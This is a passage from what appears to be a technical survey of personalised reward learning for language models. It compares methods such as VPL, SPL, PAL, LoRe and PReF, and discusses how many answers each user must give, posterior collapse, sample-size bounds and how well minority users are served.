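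This experiment also used plenty of data, with the three minority workers supplying 6,692 training comparisons in total, or more than 2,000 each. P-RLHF shows that one model can represent conflicting preferences, but provides little evidence about learning a person's tastes from ten answers.

The test on P-SOUPS also used a lot of data per user, with more than 8,000 comparisons for each of its six simulated users. GPT-4 judged the responses to 50 instructions from each user's point of view. On average, P-DPO beat the original Tulu-7B model in 89% of comparisons and a pooled DPO model in 91%. It won 70% when Tulu-7B was given the user's preference in its prompt. Its lowest win rate was 48%, against the prompted model for the user who wanted very informative answers.

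PRISM provided a test with real people and far fewer answers from each. The pooled DPO model was a stronger baseline here, because it was also given what participants had written about themselves. GPT-4o played the part of each participant, using their profile and their other choices, and preferred P-DPO in 62% to 66% of cases, depending on the version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 76 responses, from 20 people, and the versions differed by at most three responses. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models would each score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were also absent from training and had only the generic embedding, so any advantage for them came from something other than learning their individual tastes. When Li and colleagues removed the written profiles from P-DPO, it won 51% of comparisons on the same 20 people, but 65% on a larger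 sample of 70.

### Variational Preference Learning: computing the vector from answers

Poddar and colleagues' method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), trains a network called the encoder to estimate a hidden vector z from a user's labelled pairs, without storing anything per user. The vector represents whatever makes that user's choices differ from other people's.

For language, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding. The encoder combines the embeddings of the preferred and rejected response in each pair, then merges the results through an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair. It outputs a mean and a variance for each component of z, which define a Gaussian distribution, q(z | D_u), where D_u is the user's set of labelled pairs. A wide distribution means that the user's tastes are still uncertain given those pairs. A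 second network, the reward model or decoder, takes a sample of z and a new item s and outputs the reward r(s,z). The item s is a prompt with a response in the language experiments and a state of the simulated world in the robot experiments.

Nobody observes z, so the developer can't train the encoder on correct answers. The ideal would be to maximise the probability of each user's choices averaged over every possible z, but that average is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximises a quantity that is never larger than the log of this probability, known as the evidence lower bound:

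E[log σ(r(s_w,z) − r(s_l,z))] − κ·KL(q(z | D_u) ‖ p(z)),

where s_w is the preferred item, s_l is the rejected one, and z comes from the encoder's distribution for that user. The first term is the Bradley-Terry likelihood from before, now with z added. It improves only if z carries information that helps to predict this user's choices. The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from a fixed starting distribution p(z), called the prior. It discourages the encoder from memorising each training user as an isolated point, and κ sets its strength. (In a strict lower bound κ is 1, but in practice developers adjust it.)

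Poddar and colleagues also use the prior p(z) to train a policy. They draw values of z from it, compute the rewards r(s,z) for recorded behaviour, and train one policy π(a | s,z) that chooses an action a given the state s and z. This trains the policy to serve many possible users, including ones who aren't in the data. A new user labels a few pairs, the encoder turns the labels into z, and the policy acts on that z. Adapting to the user takes a single pass through the encoder and changes no parameters.

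### Putting different users' rewards on one scale

Learned rewards differ greatly in scale between users, which is a problem when one policy has to serve many values of z. If one user's rewards range over 20 points and another's over 2, the first user's rewards dominate training, even if the second user cares just as much.

Poddar and colleagues' replacement, the average probability that the user would prefer an item to others in the data, is

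r′(s,z) = the average, over other items s′, of σ(r(s,z) − r(s′,z)).

One user's rewards for three items might be 0, 1 and 2, and another's 0, 10 and 20. Averaging over the other two items changes the first user's rewards to 0.19, 0.50 and 0.81, and the second's to roughly 0, 0.50 and 1. This reduces the ratio between the two users' ranges from 10 to about 1.6. In practice, the researchers averaged over 1,000 items sampled from the data.

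They also tried simpler corrections in a maze task. Dividing each user's rewards by their average failed badly. Dividing by the largest reward worked reasonably well, but the probabilities worked better. In a task where the recorded behaviour contained no bad examples, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as the probabilities.

The new reward is again the Borda count, but computed for one user instead of a whole population. Its drawbacks do less harm than in a pooled model because it includes only that user's votes.

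### Robots that serve people with different goals

Poddar and colleagues tested complete policies only in simulated environments with simulated users. In the maze task, each user wanted an agent to go to one of two places and preferred states closer to that place. The pooled reward model averaged the two goals, and the policy trained on it went to a place neither group wanted. This is worse than the failures in the previous section, where the majority got what it wanted. VPL inferred the user's goal from a few comparisons and did about as well as a policy given the goal.

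In a second task, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two positions on a table. The pooled policy picked a position without regard to the user. Another task was to place a bowl in one of five locations in a house, for five users who ranked the locations differently. Most ranked the desk first, and the pooled reward model chose the desk for everyone. VPL recovered the individual rankings and served most users correctly, and it kept a clear lead in a version with 100 users. In a kitchen-tidying task, users sorted objects either by material or by function, and VPL identified the user's system more reliably with more questions. Some questions did not help, because both kinds of user put certain objects in the same place.

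### Choosing which questions to ask

A question that everyone answers the same way reveals nothing about z. Because VPL's encoder outputs a distribution over z, a developer can calculate in advance how informative a set of questions would be. Poddar and colleagues draw many candidate sets of two to eight questions, each a pair to compare. For each set, they run the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight). They keep the set with the highest mutual information between the answers and z, which is how much the answers should reduce uncertainty about z on average.

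In the robot experiments, the system performed as well with questions chosen this way as with twice as many random ones. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report a larger reduction, with about two chosen questions matching eight random ones. The system chooses the questions once, after training, so every new user gets the same ones and later questions don't depend on earlier answers. The researchers did not test active selection on language.

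Choosing questions by their average information suits some users better than others. If everyone answers consistently, a question that splits the population 50/50 yields 1 bit of information, one that splits it 80/20 yields 0.72 bits, and one that only 1% of people answer differently yields 0.08 bits. The method therefore favours questions about common disagreements. With a budget of two to four questions, a rare kind of user may never get the question that would identify them, so reducing the average number of questions doesn't guarantee a reduction for minority users.

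Later systems choose each question based on the user's earlier answers. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair of responses for which their current estimate of the user is most uncertain, and *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes choosing each question to reduce uncertainty about a user embedding. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) argues that such methods often need many questions in practice, and instead asks users to compare candidate responses to the prompt they have just entered.

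The most encouraging evidence from real people comes from Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), whose system, *VISTA*, extends VPL to survey answers. They used American and British respondents' recorded answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. VISTA could ask each person up to ten of 131 questions, then had to steer a language model to predict that person's other answers. It chose questions for what they would reveal about those other answers, rather than about z, and stopped when no remaining question was expected to reveal enough. On average, it asked about 8 questions and achieved 94% of the improvement that the full set of answers would have brought. Two questions were enough for 70%. A standard adaptive test, of the kind used in educational testing, achieved 42% at best.

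The system did less well on a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world. It asked about a quarter of the 33 available questions and achieved 63% of the possible improvement, which was within the margin of error of the standard test's result. In both surveys, people answer direct questions about their views, and these answers are easier to learn from than a choice between two long responses that differ in many ways.

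### Reward-model accuracy on language

For language, Poddar and colleagues tested how well VPL's reward model predicted choices on UltraFeedback-P. The encoder usually received eight of a user's labelled pairs, or between two and eight in the four-user version. The table gives reward-model accuracy and also includes the distributional model of Siththaranjan and colleagues for comparison.

| Reward model | Two users, GPT-2 | Two users, Llama 2 7B | Four users, GPT-2 |
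|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.8% | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 49.6% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 74.8% | 76.4% | 61.5% |

A gain of 25 points with two users is large, but the dataset guaranteed that the pooled model would do badly. The "users" are scoring rules, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed, about 4,000 out of 64,000. On those pairs, any prediction from a pooled model is right for one user and wrong for the other, so its accuracy can't exceed 50% when both count equally. With four users, the researchers kept every pair on which at least one user differed from the others, so the pooled model could do slightly better by following the majority.

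Another of their datasets shows how much removing the agreed pairs affects the results. It contains sentences about pets, and its two kinds of user agree that birds are best and rabbits worst but disagree about cats and dogs. The pooled model was right 63% of the time on the disputed pairs alone and 95% of the time with the agreed pairs included. VPL scored 100% on both, so including the agreed pairs reduced its advantage from 37 points to 5.

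The four-user result is also weaker than the comparison with the pooled model suggests. An ordinary reward model reached 77% when Poddar and colleagues trained it on just one of the four, the user who values honesty. The other three users may be harder to predict, but VPL's 61% probably means that the encoder often failed to identify the user. The test also included no new kinds of user, so the encoder only had to recognise one of two or four types that had appeared thousands of times in training.

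VPL coped well with careless answers. It still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels that the encoder saw. When they reversed half, which makes the labels uninformative, its accuracy fell only to the pooled model's level. On the single-user data it matched the ordinary reward model, so the extra components did no harm where there was nothing to personalise.

### When the reward stops depending on z

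A system that falls back to the pooled model when it learns nothing about the user can do so even when there is plenty to learn. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this often happened to VPL on a larger version of UltraFeedback-P. The encoder gave every user nearly the same z, so the reward model behaved almost like a pooled one. Researchers on variational autoencoders, the family of models from which VPL takes its encoder, call this posterior collapse.

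Both terms of the training objective contribute to posterior collapse. Early in training, z is mostly noise, because the encoder has not yet learned to extract a person's preferences from a few pairs of long texts. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, and can predict many choices from those alone, so it improves fastest by giving z little weight. Once the reward barely depends on z, making z more informative brings little benefit, but the KL term still penalises every departure from the prior. The encoder can reduce that penalty to zero by outputting the prior for every user. Collapse is more likely when data is sparse, because z is then noisier, and when the reward model is more powerful.

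Kim and Kim detected the problem by swapping the preferred and rejected response in each of a user's labelled pairs, which creates an imaginary user with exactly opposite tastes. An encoder that has learned something should place the two users far apart. In a run that worked, the mean of z for the imaginary user was close to minus the original mean, while the variance hardly changed. In a collapsed run, the swap changed neither the mean nor the variance.

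Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), turns this observation into part of the training loss:

L_guide = ½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η·½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here μ is the mean of z, ℓ is the logarithm of its variance, and the subscript marks the values for the imaginary opposite user. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when the means point in opposite directions and the variances agree. If the encoder gives both users the same output, the first part of the loss takes its maximum value of 1, so the loss now penalises collapse.

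SPL also passes z through a series of learned transformations, which can give it a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian with its single peak. It splits the information that guides these transformations into a part that reverses when the answers are swapped, which it uses to shift z, and a part that stays the same, which it uses to stretch z. While VPL's reward model attaches z to the embedding of the response, SPL's uses z to rescale and shift that embedding, with a stronger effect when the user's preferences are clear.

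The table shows reward-model accuracy for two sizes of Llama 3 model.

| Data and model | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two users, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four users, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four users, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four users, VPL collapsed at every strength of the KL penalty that Kim and Kim tried, and none of the components of z varied noticeably between users. SPL never collapsed, and gained between 4 and 5 points while using less than 2% more computing time. With two users, SPL gained only about 1 point. VPL did not collapse in the two-user runs shown here, and around 90% of the components of z varied between users, but it was no more accurate than the pooled model. Avoiding collapse is therefore necessary but not enough, because z can vary between users without helping to predict their preferences.

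These figures don't show that the 2024 results were wrong. The pooled model scores 62% with two users here, which would be impossible if they disagreed on every pair and counted equally. This version of the data must therefore include pairs on which they agree. Poddar and colleagues also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero for UltraFeedback-P, which removes one of the two causes of collapse, whereas Kim and Kim used small positive weights. But Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, also saw collapse in new robot tasks, and Xu and colleagues built the swap-guided loss into their survey system to prevent it.

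The swap-guided loss's own contribution to the improvement is less clear. With the 8B model and four users, adding the loss to the transformations raised accuracy from 59.1% to 62.1%. But combining the transformations with the new way of using z also gave 62.1%, and adding the loss to that combination raised accuracy only to 62.2%. With the 3B model, leaving out the loss lowered accuracy by 3 points.

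SPL also needs more comparisons from each user than its overall results suggest. In the main experiments, the encoder received up to eight per user. When Kim and Kim cut this to between two and four, SPL's lead over the pooled model in the four-user experiment fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

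## Learning a new user's preferences from a few answers, 2024 to 2025

VPL trains a network to turn a new user's answers into a vector, but that network can fail to extract anything useful. Four research groups tried a simpler method, which learns a small set of reward features from all users' comparisons and describes each user by a short list of weights on those features. For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights.

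*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person has an ideal response and prefers whatever comes closest to it. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of basic reward functions. Shenfeld and colleagues, with PReF, and Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, with the reward-feature model, arrived at almost the same formula as *LoRe* at about the same time.

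### Reward features and user weights

Write φ(x,y) for the list of feature scores that a response y to a prompt x receives, and w_u for user u's weights. The user's reward is

r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y) = w_u1·φ_1(x,y) + … + w_ud·φ_d(x,y),

where d is the number of features. A language model computes the features, so they can depend on the text in complicated ways. Only the last step, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, is linear.

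Suppose there are three features, detail, warmth and formality, and a user has the weights w = (−1, 0.5, 0). This person dislikes detail, likes warmth half as strongly and doesn't care about formality. They compare two responses. The first scores 1 higher on detail, the same on warmth and 2 higher on formality, so the difference in reward is (−1)·1 + 0.5·0 + 0·2 = −1. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 that the user prefers the first response. For someone with the weights (1, 0.5, 0), the probability would be 0.73.

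In practice the features have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the data don't determine them uniquely, because changing the weights can offset any reversible mixing of the features. To interpret the features, they asked GPT-4 to label each main direction of variation based on the responses at its two ends. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble attributes the researchers had built into the data.

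Fitting w_u is a small logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a few numbers. Let d_j be the features of the response that the user preferred in comparison j, minus the features of the one they rejected. The fixed features supply every d_j, so the only unknowns are the weights. The system minimises

L(w) = −Σ log σ(w·d_j) + (β/2)·‖w‖².

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second, which PReF includes, penalises large weights so that a perfectly consistent user's weights don't grow without limit. The total loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a computer can minimise it almost instantly.

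One way to do so, leaving out the penalty, is to start with all weights at zero and repeatedly add a multiple of Σ(1 − σ(w·d_j))·d_j. Each answer moves the weights towards the features of the preferred response, and surprising answers move them further. Suppose the user in the example rejects the first response, so that d_1 = (−1, 0, −2). The model had given this choice a probability of 50%, so a step of size 1 changes the weights to (−0.5, 0, −1). The estimate now gives formality twice the weight of detail, although this user doesn't care about formality.

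A second answer helps to separate the two. The user rejects a response that is more detailed but less formal, with a difference of (1, 0, −1), so d_2 = (−1, 0, 1). The current weights gave this choice a probability of 38%, and one update changes them to about (−1.12, 0, −0.38). Most of the weight is now on detail. The weight on warmth is still zero because neither pair differed in warmth.

The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which represents no preference, whereas the shrinkage formula discussed earlier pulls them towards the population mean. Pulling towards zero doesn't favour the majority, but the system then starts with no information about what most people like.

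### What users share and what each user gets

PAL builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Chen and colleagues learn a function f that maps responses into a space where distance reflects how different they seem to people. In one version of PAL, the reward is

r_u(x,y) = −‖f(x,y) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = w_u1·p_1 + … + w_uK·p_K.

The points p_1 to p_K are prototypes, typical ideal points that all users share. A user's ideal point a_u is a weighted average of these prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The second version replaces distance with a measure of similarity and lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of their formula, with one reward feature per prototype.

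The preferences a linear model can represent depend on its features. If length is the only feature, the reward can only rise or fall steadily as responses get longer. Adding the square of the length lets the model represent someone who likes medium-length answers, as an ideal point can. If ℓ is the length of a response and a is the ideal length, the ideal-point reward is −(ℓ − a)² = −ℓ² + 2aℓ − a². The last term is the same for every response, so it can be dropped, which leaves a weighted sum of ℓ² and ℓ with weights −1 and 2a.

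LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, learns a linear map from the 4,096 numbers with which an existing reward model represents each response to a few basis rewards. It also requires each user's weights on the basis rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, which limits who the model can represent. Suppose one basis reward has the weights (−1, 0, 0) in the three-feature example and another has (0, 1, 0). No mixture of the two can represent somebody who likes detail. The closest match for the user with (−1, 0.5, 0) is a mixture with weights (−0.67, 0.33, 0), which ranks every pair of responses correctly but with less confidence, predicting 34% instead of 27% for the pair above.

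PReF and the reward-feature model allow any weights, including negative ones. Barreto and colleagues replace the final layer of a language model with one output for each feature, and train the whole model together with the weights of the people in the training data.

| Method | Shared by all users | Fitted to each user | Choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Function f and K prototypes | K weights that add up to one | None |
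| PReF | Base reward functions, 6 or 8 in the experiments | One weight per function, with a penalty on large weights | One at a time, using earlier answers |
| LoRe | Basis rewards computed from a fixed reward model | One weight per basis reward, adding up to one | None |
| Reward-feature model | Features, often 32, from a fully trained language model | One weight per feature | None |

Learning the features is harder than fitting a new user, because training has to find the features and the weights at the same time. The loss is no longer convex, so training can end in a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the data in a matrix with one row per user, one column per pair of responses, and the users' choices as entries. If a few features explain everyone's choices, a few patterns should account for most of the matrix, and singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear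 algebra, can find them. They use these patterns as a starting point, then refine the features and weights by maximum likelihood. Leaving out either this starting point or the penalty on large weights made results vary more between training runs.

Their method needs several people to judge the same pair of responses, which most datasets don't provide. In PRISM, people held their own conversations, so their judgements don't overlap. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the participants from their profiles and judge new pairs. With 50 simulated users per pair, this produced about 110,000 choices and filled roughly 3% of the matrix of users and response pairs.

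### Choosing informative questions

PReF is the only one of the four methods that chooses its questions. It keeps a record of how much the user's answers have revealed about each combination of features:

H = Σ σ′(w·d_j)·d_j·d_jᵀ + β·I.

Here σ′ is the slope of σ, which is largest when the predicted choice is close, and I is the identity matrix. PReF looks for a new pair whose feature difference d makes dᵀH⁻¹d as large as possible, that is, one that differs in a way earlier questions have barely tested. After a single answer about a pair that differs by (1, 0, 2), the system has no information about warmth, (0, 1, 0), or about how the user trades detail against formality, (2, 0, −1), so it would ask about one of these next.

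The ideal pair of responses may not exist yet, so PReF can also steer a language model to write two with opposite scores on the combination in question. On simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Unlike VPL's, PReF's rule for choosing questions doesn't favour common disagreements. It will select questions about warmth even if 99% of people feel the same way about it, which should help unusual users, provided that warmth is among the learned features.

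### How many answers a new user has to give

Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length, its proportion of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 possible users. The reward-feature model wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own 32 features from the choices of 60 training users. They then tested it on 500 new users. The pooled reward model predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices correctly.

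| Answers from each new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, the personalised model predicted worse than the pooled one because it started without knowing what most people like. With 10 to 30 answers, it predicted much better than the pooled model, and further answers added little. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average weights of all training users until a new user has answered some questions. This could avoid many of the early errors, but it would again put minority users at a disadvantage at the start, because the average favours the majority.

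The features must come from training that takes into account who made each choice. When Barreto and colleagues fitted new weights to the internal features of the pooled model, accuracy after 10 answers was only 62.9%, about the same as without personalisation. A more flexible method, which also adjusts part of the shared network, reached at most 55% with 10 answers and 57% with 100.

They also put 10 of each user's choices in the prompts of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of 2024. Both models predicted the user's next choice no better than chance. Such models rarely encounter preferences about adverbs and vowels. For a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, the two models scored 62% and 64%, but Gemini did just as well without any examples.

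Better predictions also led to better responses. Barreto and colleagues used the reward-feature model, fitted with 30 answers, to pick from up to 40 candidate responses. Its choices were better than the pooled model's by the users' own criteria, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much data PReF saves by sharing features across users. They gave 84 simulated users two traits each, such as a taste for concise and humorous answers, and kept a fifth for testing. PReF needed about five answers from a user to overtake the pooled model. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to perform equally well, which meant more than 500 comparisons from each user. Each separate model began from the same pretrained language model, and the researchers tuned the training for small and large amounts of data, so the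 baseline was not weak. The result supports the earlier argument that few people could supply enough answers for a reward model of their own.

In the same test, PReF scored about the same as VPL after 5 answers (77% against 78%) and higher after 20 (85% against 80%). PAL reached 61%. The paper describes these scores as win rates in one place and as ranking accuracy in another. VPL did not improve between 10 and 20 answers. Its encoder has to summarise all the answers in one pass, whereas logistic regression refits the weights to every answer.

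### Results on real people's data

PAL did much better in its own paper. Chen and colleagues trained it on the Reddit summaries that Li and colleagues had relabelled by length. They then relabelled the choices of 31 other workers in the same way at random, and fitted each worker's weights to 10 of their answers. PAL predicted 91.6% of these workers' remaining choices, compared with about 55% for both the pooled model and P-RLHF.

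Most of that gap exists because PAL used the 10 answers and neither baseline did. The task was also easy, because PAL had two prototypes and only needed to find out which of two types a worker belonged to. Going from 10 answers to 100 raised its accuracy by less than half a point.

Bose and colleagues compared more methods on more varied data, including the Reddit workers' original choices. The table shows accuracy for people not in the training data.

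| Data | Answers per new user | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, original choices | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM results come from 1,000 new simulated users, each a weighted mixture of ten reward models. LoRe assumes this structure, so the test shows how well it works when its assumption is true. The pairs were also easy to judge, because each consisted of the user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses.

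On the real choices of 20 new Reddit workers, LoRe beat the pooled model by only 2.4 points, even with 50 answers from each worker. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that Reddit annotators mostly agree. It also suggests that the 36-point gain in the relabelled data depended on the artificial disagreement.

The PRISM result is the most impressive and the hardest to explain. It covers 643 real people, and about four answers from each raised accuracy by 10 points, but in the adverb experiment even five answers were not enough to match the pooled model. Real preferences may be simpler than combinations of 13 independent tastes, and weights that must add up to one are easier to fit with little data. Even so, LoRe was exactly as accurate for new people as for those in its training data, while PAL was 12 points less accurate for new people. These papers usually report their own method as the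 best, and the same rival method does well in one paper and badly in another, so independent retests are stronger evidence.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments in which people judged personalised responses as they received them. The 28 volunteers were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, with a focus on science and engineering. Each answered 15 questions chosen by PReF, then made 15 more comparisons, each between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalised revision of it. The volunteers preferred the revisions 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

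This result shows that features derived entirely from simulated users can be useful to real people. It is less clear how much of the gain came from personalisation, because the study didn't test revisions chosen by a pooled reward model. Some revisions may have won because most people in this fairly uniform group liked the same changes.

### How the number of raters limits the error

A new user's weights are only as good as the features, and the features depend on who supplied the training data. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on the resulting error. Suppose m randomly chosen raters make n comparisons each. Let L_S be a reward model's average loss on these comparisons and L_D its expected loss on a new comparison by a randomly chosen user, with losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any given model, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

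|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/(3m))·[g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ).

The left side is how far off the developer's estimate of the model's quality can be when it is based on the training data. On the right, g grows as the developer requires more certainty, which means a smaller δ. V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to another for the same person, averaged over people. V_between measures how much people's average losses differ from each other. It is large if the model works well for some users and badly for others.

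When there are many raters, the limit is close to √(2g·(V_within/n + V_between)/m). Collecting more answers from each rater (raising n) reduces only the V_within term, so the limit approaches a floor of about √(2g·V_between/m). The floor remains because more answers from the same people can't show what other people want. Adding raters (raising m) reduces both terms, and the limit falls towards zero.

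As an invented example, suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 comparisons, V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and δ is 5%. The formula then gives the limits in the table.

| Raters | Answers per rater | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

With 100 raters, even infinitely many answers from each would lower the limit only from 0.043 to 0.042. For a fixed budget, the limit is always lowest with one answer per rater, although Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting so many people may not be feasible.

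Asking each person only one question would also be a poor way to learn reward features. Almost any weights can explain a single choice, so training could not learn how a person's choices are related. The formula does not account for this problem because it applies to a model fixed in advance. A second result in the paper covers a model selected by training, and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could choose from. In practice, it is therefore best to recruit as many people as possible and ask each just enough questions to estimate their weights, probably tens rather than thousands.

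Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for PAL. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that f is linear, they limit the extra error for new users to

√((D² + D·K²)/N) + √(K/m),

where N is the number of training users, D is the length of the list of numbers that represents a response, K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of answers per user. The first term is the error in the shared parts, and only more training users can reduce it. The second is the error in the new user's weights. It implies that the number of answers a new user must give grows with K, which may be 2 or 5, and not with D, which is often in the hundreds or thousands.

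Many experiments in this field do the opposite of what both results recommend. For example, some versions of Reddit TL;DR have thousands of answers but keep only the five or ten busiest annotators. If 10% of people share a preference, there is a 35% chance that ten randomly chosen raters include nobody who has it. If 1% share it, the chance is 37% with 100 raters and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000.

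In experiments, the reward-feature model's accuracy for new users rose when the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, in line with the theory. But each rater supplied about the same number of answers, so the total amount of data also grew. The experiments didn't test how best to divide a fixed number of answers among raters.

### Why a low average error doesn't protect a minority

L_D is an average over all users, so a small group has little effect on it. If a group makes up a share s of users, L_D guarantees only that the group's own average loss is at most L_D/s. With an overall loss of 0.1, a group with 20% of users could have a loss of up to 0.5. For a group with 1% of users, the bound is 10, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1. A model could fail such a group completely while adding at most 0.01 to the average.

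Recruiting more raters at random helps, because it makes unusual people more likely to appear in the data. But training still minimises the average error, and 10 unusual raters among 1,000 have little influence on that average. A developer who cares about small groups would have to recruit more people from them than a random sample contains, and measure accuracy for each group. This is difficult when the groups are defined by preferences that nobody has measured yet.

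Both results also assume that raters come from the same population as users. Barreto and colleagues dropped this assumption by drawing raters from populations with a different mix of tastes. Both models became less accurate for new users, but the pooled model's accuracy fell much more. Adapting to the individual makes up for some of the bias in who supplied the data, as long as the raters' choices revealed the features that the new users care about.

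### Preferences that the features cannot express

A new user's answers change the weights but not the features. Suppose a user loves jokes, and the only features are detail, warmth and formality. If two responses score the same on all three and only one is funny, their feature difference is (0, 0, 0). The predicted probability that the user prefers the funny one is then σ(0) = 50% for every choice of weights, no matter how many times the user has picked it.

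The model can recover only preferences that are weighted sums of the features (their span). Suppose a user wants funnier responses, but humour is not one of the features. If funny responses also tend to be warm, the user's weight on warmth will rise, and the model will predict some choices correctly. But a language model that follows these weights will make its responses warmer rather than funnier.

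PAL and LoRe have a narrower limit because they model each user as a weighted average of prototypes or basis rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users outside the region the prototypes enclose. If someone wants shorter answers than any prototype represents, PAL assigns them the nearest prototype's preferences.

The learned features are most likely to miss rare preferences, because few raters hold them and capturing them reduces the training loss very little. Shenfeld and colleagues found little further benefit from using more than six features for PRISM when each user supplied 40 answers. They suggest choosing the number of features by measuring how much of the variation in people's choices each additional pattern explains, and stopping where the gains level off. A pattern that matters to 1% of users explains little of the total variation, so this rule will probably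 leave it out.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated users based on three ideal points. When every user matched one of these points exactly, PAL was 91% accurate with three prototypes and 84% accurate with two. In the two-prototype case, one prototype settled near one group of users, and the other fell between the remaining two groups and matched neither. When users were mixtures of the three ideal points, two prototypes matched two of the points and left out the third.

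The same limit may have affected the results of the PReF study. Some volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the method's features, which came from just seven attributes, may have included nothing that mattered to the second group.

Adding features makes it less likely that a preference is missing, but every extra weight requires more answers from every user. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could easily add hand-made features for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. This works only for qualities someone has thought of. Chen and colleagues propose updating the prototypes as new users arrive, which would let the system learn a missing preference once enough people who share it have used the system. The raters in the training data must also differ from each other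 in enough ways, a condition researchers examined more closely in 2026.

Other methods don't rely on a fixed list of features. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the reward model's parameters for each user. The adjustment is a product of two small matrices, B·W_u, where all users share B and only W_u is personal. This can change how the model represents a response as well as how it scores that representation, but the shared matrix limits which changes are possible. On Reddit TL;DR, the method reached 74.7% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 73.3% for the best earlier method.

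*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* estimates a user's reward function from a small sample of their choices. It uses neural processes, which are networks that infer a whole function from a few examples, so the reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of fixed features. But the network learns from its training users which kinds of reward function are likely, so it too may fail for someone whose preferences resemble none of theirs.

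## Tests of personalised reward models and the behaviour they produce, 2025 to 2026

Two research groups have independently compared the methods described so far. Dong and colleagues asked which users gain from personalisation and by how much. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, asked whether a more accurate reward model makes a language model behave more as its user wants.

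### Gains depend on how much users disagree

Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches on PersonalLLM, P-SOUPS and the original choices of five Reddit TL;DR annotators. One, group preference optimisation (GPO), is a small network that predicts a user's next choice from embeddings of their past comparisons. It is trained on many users in turn, so it learns how to predict choices from examples rather than learning one person's preferences. The table shows reward-model accuracy with the largest training sets.

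| Method | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| User ID in front of the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Separate reward model per user | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Li and colleagues' shared model with user embeddings | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
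| In-context learning with three past comparisons | 51% | 49% | 48% |

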